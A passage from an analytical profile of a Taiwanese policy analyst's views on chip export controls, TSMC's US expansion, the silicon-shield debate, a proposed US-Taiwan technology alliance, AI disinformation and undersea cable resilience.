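Military use is another problem for the proposal. Hsu and Reynolds would have kept controls on military applications, but they wrote that China blurs the line between civilian and military technology. It is hard to see how an inspector could confirm that a data centre full of unrestricted chips was doing only civilian work. Stopping sales also would not disable the chips China already had.

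On the Taiwan Frontlines podcast episode *How AI is Shaping Taiwan's Security, Society, and Strategy*, Hsu told Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, that China could match US performance by training its models on more "good enough" chips and using more electricity. He had made a similar point to Reynolds about the weakened chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, saying that customers there would just need more of them.

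The arithmetic is plausible up to a point. If a Chinese chip did a third of the work of an American one, three times as many would supply the same raw computing power. They would probably use more electricity, and some of the gain would go to waste as more chips waited for data from one another. China would also have to get hold of that many chips. Hsu told Tu in the same exchange that China had fallen behind in making AI chips because of export controls, among other causes, though it was catching up in running finished models. So by his own account the controls did slow China down, and the limits on chipmaking machines are probably the ones that matter most for a strategy based on quantity. (The view that controls help in the short term but are bad for the United States in the long run, from the same episode, is Tu's.)

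In the 2025 memo, Hsu asked only that controls be clear and leave American firms able to innovate, and he did not repeat the call for unrestricted chip sales. His next project is *Tools of Leverage*, a report with Heberto Limas-Villers on American and allied leadership in chipmaking equipment, which Hudson scheduled for launch on 7 December 2026. Hudson warns in its announcement that China is moving to replace and surpass the United States. The report's focus fits the part of the 2024 proposal that kept controls on such equipment. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment at home, a view Hsu could probably accept.

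### The 2023 warning after three years

Onshoring has gone much further than Hsieh and Hsu feared. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona rose from $40 billion to $65 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the company committed another $100 billion. Its representative told Hsu's panel that the plan now covered six advanced chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, and that the first plant had a very high yield, meaning that few of its chips were defective. In January 2026 Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries as part of a trade agreement, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide them with $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Hsieh and Hsu had asked for a trade agreement as an alternative to onshoring, but this one required more onshoring.

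The damage they predicted has not appeared so far. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, said during Trump's second term that Taiwan's share of the world chip market was higher than when Trump first left office. Tufts University quotes his answer to people in Taipei who say the industry is being hollowed out: "What are you talking about?" In *How TSMC Keeps Taiwan Ahead Despite US Expansion*, by Chen and LaMattina, the industry adviser Jason Ho says TSMC keeps its newest technology and its research in Taiwan, one generation ahead of its American plants. Hsu recommended much the same in 2022.

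The AI boom makes this an imperfect test, though. It brought TSMC enormous demand that nobody had anticipated when Hsieh and Hsu wrote, so the company can absorb costs that might have hurt it in an ordinary market. Their argument about research budgets would look stronger if demand fell while the expensive American plants were still new.

The United States also still depends on Taiwan for chips. TSMC produced wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in Arizona in October 2025. But David Feith, a former White House official and a colleague of Hsu's at Hudson, told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that, contrary to rumour, this did not mean the United States would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months, the Taipei Times reported. Benard and Feith argue in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* that Taiwan will stay indispensable until America can reproduce its packaging, testing and supplier networks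 as well as its plants. Hsu made the same point at Brookings.

Washington's goal of 40 percent domestic production would be a harder test of the 2023 warning. Taipei has replied that such a shift is impossible. Hsu's account of how Taiwan took decades to build its supply network supports Taipei's position, at least for the next several years. But if the United States did get close to 40 percent, its need for Taiwan would shrink in a way it has not with a few plants in Arizona.

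In 2026 Taiwan moved to curb sales of AI chips to China, which runs against the policy that Hsu and Reynolds proposed. By their reasoning, China would have less to lose from a war if it bought fewer Taiwanese chips. But Taiwan may gain more from Washington's trust than it loses in leverage over Beijing, particularly since American controls had already reduced that leverage.

### Partners and entanglement

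Some analysts think production abroad makes Taiwan safer. Glenn Tiffert of Stanford's Hoover Institution said in September 2026 that Taiwan should expand chip production with trusted partners overseas and avoid depending too heavily on the chip industry, as reported in Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026). The Stimson Center suggests that joint work on AI chips could reinforce the shield by tying Taiwanese and American interests together. On this view, a large TSMC presence in Arizona gives American workers, customers and politicians a stake in a company that still depends on Taiwan for its newest technology. The argument holds only as long as TSMC depends on Taiwan in this way.

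Other critics of the shield object that if dependence on Taiwanese chips gives Washington a reason to defend Taiwan, it also gives Washington a reason to fight China. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* estimates that each combatant in such a war would likely lose tens or hundreds of thousands of lives, that the war would risk nuclear escalation, and that it could cost the global economy tens of trillions of dollars. Goldstein (2026) raises the same worry in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. An American who accepts these estimates could reasonably want the dependence to end, however useful it is to Taiwan. The usual reply is that a credible American commitment makes war less likely to start. The disagreement is largely about whether the chips do more to deter a war than to raise the risk of the United States being drawn into one.

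Melanie Sisson, a Brookings fellow on the 2023 panel with Hsu, took a middle position, saying that the United States had many reasons to care about Taiwan besides chips and that a more diverse supply would remove one tool China could use to manipulate Washington and Taipei. Hsu answered that Beijing's real red line was a formal declaration of independence by Taiwan, and that chips were a "strategic signal". If a declaration of independence is what would start a war, moving some chip production to Arizona matters less to Taiwan's safety than he and Hsieh had claimed in an article five months earlier.

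## AI governance, resilient networks and a Taiwan–US alliance

Since 2024 Hsu has treated AI mainly as something friendly countries should build, supply and protect together. He has said much less about the rules AI developers should follow.

He took part in several of Hudson's AI events in late 2025, mostly asking questions. On 3 November he interviewed Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman who had served on a congressional task force on AI. The agenda in Hudson Institute's *America's AI Challenge* (2025) lists him as moderator of a 19 November panel on specialised AI, as opposed to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and on how Washington could give it more weight. His Hudson biography also lists him as a speaker at a December event on US-Taiwan AI cooperation, but Hudson's page for the event does not. The questions he asked as a moderator are weak evidence of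 his own views, so his articles and testimony are a better guide.

Hsu's most direct link to AI safety is a job at Liquid AI, where, according to an older Hudson Institute biography, he was senior adviser on policy and international partnerships and worked on policy and regulation for AI safety and ethics. His current Hudson biography omits the role, which may mean it has ended. No statement by Hsu on loss of control over AI, catastrophic risk, safety testing or binding rules for frontier models has turned up.

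### A technology security alliance

Hsu's fullest plan for cooperation is in the 2024 article that also proposed monitored chip sales to China. Hsu and Reynolds wanted the United States and Taiwan to form a "technology security alliance" with Japan, South Korea and others in the region. Security, trade and economic officials would meet chip designers, manufacturers and packaging firms to discuss AI, quantum computing and 5G mobile networks.

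They describe the alliance as a hybrid of NATO and NAFTA, the former North American trade pact. But their proposal is closer to a standing committee, with no promise of mutual defence and no tariff cuts. Its main purpose would be to stop Washington from surprising its partners. American officials would consult allies about export controls and investment rules, and would give companies enough notice to rearrange their supply chains. Chipmakers have good reason to want this, since a new plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. But the same notice would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile whatever Washington was about to ban.

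Hsu and Reynolds wanted the American government to create a fast-track visa for skilled technology workers. Taiwanese engineers could then staff the new plants in Arizona while local colleges trained their successors. Hsu and Reynolds say this would not threaten American jobs because such jobs had never existed in the United States. That is wrong, since Intel has made chips in Arizona for decades. A shortage of trained workers would still justify the visa, but they don't discuss what Taiwan would lose if many of its engineers left.

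Hsu and Reynolds argue for joint standards because shared technical rules let equipment from different makers work together. If China is cut off, they argue, it will write its own rules, and countries that depend on China for trade or technology may adopt them. American and allied firms would then find it harder to sell there. The alliance is supposed to prevent this by having its members develop standards together, but Hsu and Reynolds don't name a standard for AI or a body that would write one. They are concerned with technical compatibility, such as how a phone connects to a 5G network, while AI safety researchers usually discuss standards for matters such as how a developer should test a model before releasing it.

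Hsu has been less specific about data and joint development. In his conversation with Ethan Tu on Taiwan Frontlines, he asked how data governance and federated learning shape Taiwan's AI strategy and how Taiwan could depend less on foreign models, but he did not offer a data scheme of his own. In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Tu gave the example of a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays held by separate hospitals.

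In December 2025 he moderated a Hudson panel on weapons codevelopment and coproduction, in which Taiwan and the United States would design equipment together or build it in both countries. The approach could suit Taiwan, which has the factories, but its military is only beginning to adopt AI, according to Chao and Bresnick (2026) in *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*.

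Governments have already tried something like Hsu's alliance. In 2022 the United States proposed the "Chip 4" group with Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to make the chip supply more secure. According to a commentary in Taiwan News, the group never became a substantive institution. A newer American initiative, Pax Silica, covers the AI supply chain and had 14 signatories by April 2026, including Japan and South Korea. The Stimson Center reports that Taiwan supported the declaration, but Taiwan is not on its list of signatories. In March 2026 Taiwan's vice president, Hsiao Bi-khim, was still calling for Taiwan to be included, according to Focus Taiwan's *VP Hsiao highlights Taiwan-U.S. AI collaboration* (2026).

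None of the 14 governments formally recognises Taiwan as a state, which probably makes a joint signature awkward. Hsu and Reynolds don't say how their alliance would get around this. The United States and Taiwan have issued a joint statement on Pax Silica, so bilateral agreements may be more practical. However, they would give Taiwan no say in what the other members decide.

The Taiwan News commentary, by contrast, is about safeguards. It describes three advanced democracies that each keep their AI rules light for fear of falling behind the others, and suggests that a loose common framework would make it easier for all of them to adopt basic safeguards. The alliance Hsu and Reynolds describe would not solve that problem, because its members would coordinate on chips, workers and trade rules but each would still decide alone how strictly to regulate AI.

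### Information manipulation

Hsu comes closer to discussing how to regulate AI's effects on society when he talks about propaganda. Introducing the podcast with Tu, he said AI was amplifying disinformation, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", a term for attempts to change how a population thinks and behaves. He has worked for Tu's organisation, Taiwan AI Labs, so the interview was friendly, but he pushed Tu on the details.

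He asked for one or two cases where bots or synthetic media had measurably changed people's behaviour. Tu described a rumour during the COVID-19 pandemic that Taiwan was running out of toilet paper, and said the same story later appeared in Japan, Australia and the United States. He also said fake accounts used to be easy to spot because they had no profile or picture, but generative AI now gives them a history and lets them reply to people. His lab still detects them by their patterns of activity.

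This doesn't quite answer Hsu's question, because Tu showed that stories spread and that fake accounts had become more convincing, but didn't measure what people did as a result. The toilet paper rumour also predates the generative AI tools that worry Hsu most. *The Digital Front Line* (2025), Hudson Institute's record of an event it held in September 2025, contains a clearer example of synthetic media. Rob Wittman, a Republican congressman, said that after he gave a press conference in Taiwan, someone used the footage to make a fake video of him endorsing the DPP's presidential candidate. He blamed China. He said Google confirmed that the video was fake and took it down, but nobody showed that it changed any votes.

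Hsu then noted that the EU had passed laws to regulate platforms and that Taiwan had debated doing so, and he asked Tu "how exactly" a government should address the problem. Tu replied that platforms earn money from fake accounts and fake traffic, while the Taiwanese government has to buy more advertising to get accurate information to people. He compared manipulation to carbon dioxide, saying that platforms should remove as much manipulation as they can and that the government should tax those that fail to do so.

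The tax is Tu's proposal, and Hsu did not say whether he supported it. It would give platforms a financial reason to act without officials ordering them to delete particular posts. But manipulation is far harder to measure than carbon emissions. Someone would have to decide which accounts were fake, and Tu had just explained that this was getting harder. Platforms might also make fake accounts harder for outsiders to count. Tu said another obstacle was that the big platforms often ignore Taiwan's rules.

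### Keeping Taiwan connected

Quickly correcting a false story requires a working network, and Hsu has written more about networks than about any other part of this subject. A blockade, the subject of his Yale war game, would put those networks at risk. In September 2023 he and Richard Chen, a retired admiral and former vice minister of defence, published *Keeping Taiwan Online*. According to Project Syndicate's summary, they urged Taiwan to develop its own satellite communications.

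Chen was a legislator by the time he joined Hsu at the Hudson event in 2025. Hsu argued there that cyber resilience deters attacks as well as defending against them, because China gains less from an attack, and so has less reason to launch one, if Taiwan's government, banks and army can keep working through it. Wittman put more weight on retaliation and wanted Taiwan and the United States to hit back twice as hard. Unlike retaliation, Hsu's approach still works when nobody can prove who was responsible, as is often the case when undersea cables are damaged.

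Hsu testified to the USCC about undersea cables in March 2026. In his written statement, *Part of Your World* (2026), he says that Taiwan has 24 cables, of which 14 are international and 10 are domestic. They come ashore at about eight stations, mostly near New Taipei City in the north and Kaohsiung in the south.

The Matsu Islands, a Taiwanese archipelago close to the Chinese coast, are the clearest example of what a cable break can do. In February 2023 a Chinese fishing boat cut one of the islands' cables, and six days later a Chinese cargo ship cut another. For more than 50 days, 14,000 residents relied on a microwave link that carried 2.2 gigabits per second, about a quarter of what they normally used. Hsu rejects China's explanation that the two cuts were a coincidence. He may be right, but his own figures show that accidents are common. The world has 100 to 200 cable faults a year,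 and Vietnam had five cables cut in 2023, mainly by anchors, fishing and natural events.

Hsu's most alarming claim is that China could remove 99 percent of Taiwan's bandwidth by cutting three clusters of cables near the Bashi Channel, between Taiwan and the Philippines. The Taipei Times, reporting the hearing, gave his figure as up to 95 percent, and only if the cuts were combined with cyberattacks and satellite jamming. Later that year, in *The Cables Beneath the Strait of Hormuz Are a National Security Test* (2026), Hsu attributed the claim to "our own modeling". His written testimony describes no modelling, and the nearest footnote cites an article on a website called EditorialGE. It is also hard to see how cuts south of Taiwan would disable the cables that land in the north and run to Japan. Taiwan is vulnerable, but Hsu does not give enough support for the 99 percent figure.

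He also cites an estimate from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University that losing digital communications would cost Taiwan $55 million a day. Taiwan's economy produces more than $2 billion a day, so the estimate seems low for a near-total blackout. Hsu says the wider effects on chip supply and world markets would be far greater.

Taiwan has no cable repair ship, and Hsu puts the average repair time worldwide at more than 40 days, although a Japanese ship fixed one of Taiwan's international cables within two weeks in 2025. He says repairs would be practically impossible during a war.

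The cables carry more than 100 terabits per second, and satellites can replace only a little of that. Hsu warns against taking too much comfort from Ukraine, where Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, kept soldiers and officials connected. Western Ukraine still had land cables to Poland and other neighbours, which Taiwan lacks. He therefore wants to reserve satellite capacity for the government, the armed forces, hospitals and banks, as Taiwan already does with about 700 emergency hotspots.

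Taiwan can't count on Starlink. Talks with SpaceX failed because Taiwanese law required a local partner with majority ownership, and Hsu is also wary of Elon Musk's business interests in China. Taiwan planned to launch six of its own satellites from 2026, but Hsu says uninterrupted backup would take hundreds. He prefers using several satellite suppliers, including OneWeb, Amazon and Astranis, so that no single company can leave Taiwan offline. He doesn't ask Taiwan to relax its ownership rule, which is surprising because he spent much of his term as a legislator trying to loosen rules for technology companies.

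Most of his recommendations are for the US Congress. He wants it to pay for a surveillance network along the cable routes, buy repair ships for the western Pacific and support Taiwan's satellite programme. He also asks for American freedom-of-navigation operations in the Taiwan Strait and joint drills with Taiwan's coast guard. This is bolder than the position he and Hsieh took in 2023, when they warned Washington against provocative gestures. He wants Taiwan to buy a repair ship, perhaps jointly with Japan, and set up a task force modelled on the command centre that ran its response to COVID-19. The task force would bring ministries, the coast guard, the intelligence services and telephone companies under one plan.

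Hsu has pursued sanctions further than any of his other recommendations. In his article on the Strait of Hormuz, he backs the Strategic Subsea Cables Act, which senators had by then added to the annual defence bill. It would require the president to freeze the assets and revoke the visas of foreigners who sabotage cables. It would also punish the insurers, ship registries and port operators that keep the ships involved at sea. Insurers that do business in dollars have a lot to lose from sanctions, even if a ship's captain may not care about an American visa.

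Hsu acknowledges the main objection, that investigators often can't tell sabotage from carelessness. He answers that better intelligence and cooperation with allies will identify the saboteurs. That would help in some cases, but the ships he describes change their names and flags and switch off their tracking systems so that nobody can prove intent. He doesn't consider a rule making owners pay for any cable their ships break, regardless of intent, which would avoid this problem. He also exaggerates when he writes that cutting a cable has effectively no consequences for the culprit. As he told the commission, Taiwan detained the Hongtai 58 after it cut a cable to the Penghu Islands in February 2025, and a court sentenced its Chinese captain to three years in prison.

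### Making Taiwan indispensable

Much of this depends on American money, ships and political will. In a December 2025 Taipei Times article about the Trump administration's new National Security Strategy, Hsu considered how far Taiwan could rely on them. He thought the strategy made the American commitment less certain but did not abandon Taiwan. He wrote that earlier administrations had mostly described support for Taiwan as a defence of democracy, while this one based it on what Taiwan does for American power and prosperity. In his view, Taiwan therefore had to make itself indispensable, and the benefits of the partnership had to exceed what Washington would pay to defend the island.

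He proposed that Taiwan talk less about shared values and more about its part in AI supply chains, advanced manufacturing and regional defence. He also wanted it to build up stockpiles, civil defence and asymmetric weapons, and to seek closer ties with Japan, Europe and other powers, because he considered reliance on Washington alone "increasingly risky". He called on Taiwan to settle its internal disputes over defence spending, arguing that allies are less willing to take risks for a country that seems unwilling to take risks in its own defence.

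Less than three months later, he applied the last point to his own party. The Legislative Yuan's opposition majority, which includes the KMT, had repeatedly blocked the government's proposed special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion) over eight years. At the cable hearing in Washington, Hsu said the legislature must pass the budget and that national security "cannot be a partisan issue".

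The United States depends on Taiwan's products, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Washington should use this dependence to explain why Taiwan's stability matters. But the dependence does not mean that the United States is willing to fight for Taiwan. An article in Lawfare describes doubts that it would risk war with China over Taiwan at a time of political dysfunction and public fatigue with foreign wars. In March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that deterring China was now a second-tier priority, behind defending the United States and the Western Hemisphere, according to The Washington Times (2026).

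Hsu supplied some of the best evidence against his own argument. In *Taiwan's Tech Companies Must Find Their Voice in Washington*, he and Patrick Wilson write that Taiwanese firms did everything the administration asked and more. President Trump still accused Taiwan of stealing America's chip industry and called a $14 billion arms package a "point of leverage". If indispensability worked as Hsu hoped, the US should have treated such a useful country better.

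Hsu and Wilson blame a lack of lobbying. They argue that Japanese, South Korean and German companies lobby in Washington, while Taiwanese ones prefer to stay in the background. They cite TSMC as a success, since it opened a Washington office in 2020 and the administration treats it as a partner. But TSMC's investments and chips would get it attention anyway, so its treatment is weak evidence of what lobbying achieves. Wilson also had an interest in the conclusion. Hudson listed him in November 2025 as vice president of government relations at MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer.

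A deeper problem is that a transactional ally can keep demanding more. Taiwan can't easily take back a plant it has built in America, whereas a US president can reconsider a promise of protection at any time. A May 2026 opinion article in the Taipei Times similarly argues that cooperation can't stay limited to "concessions for protection". It proposes allowing some production abroad but keeping research, supply-chain management and most manufacturing in Taiwan, and using investment and purchases of American energy as bargaining tools. Percy Yixuanchen Yu adds that an "AI shield" protects Taiwan only if Taiwan has a resilient society, its own diplomatic voice and a security policy with democratic approval.

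Hsu would probably agree with most of this, since he also calls for civil defence, unity and more partners. Japan and Europe could help Taiwan with repair ships, satellites and trade, but they could not replace the American military in a war. Even if Taiwan followed all of his advice, it would still depend on decisions made in Washington.
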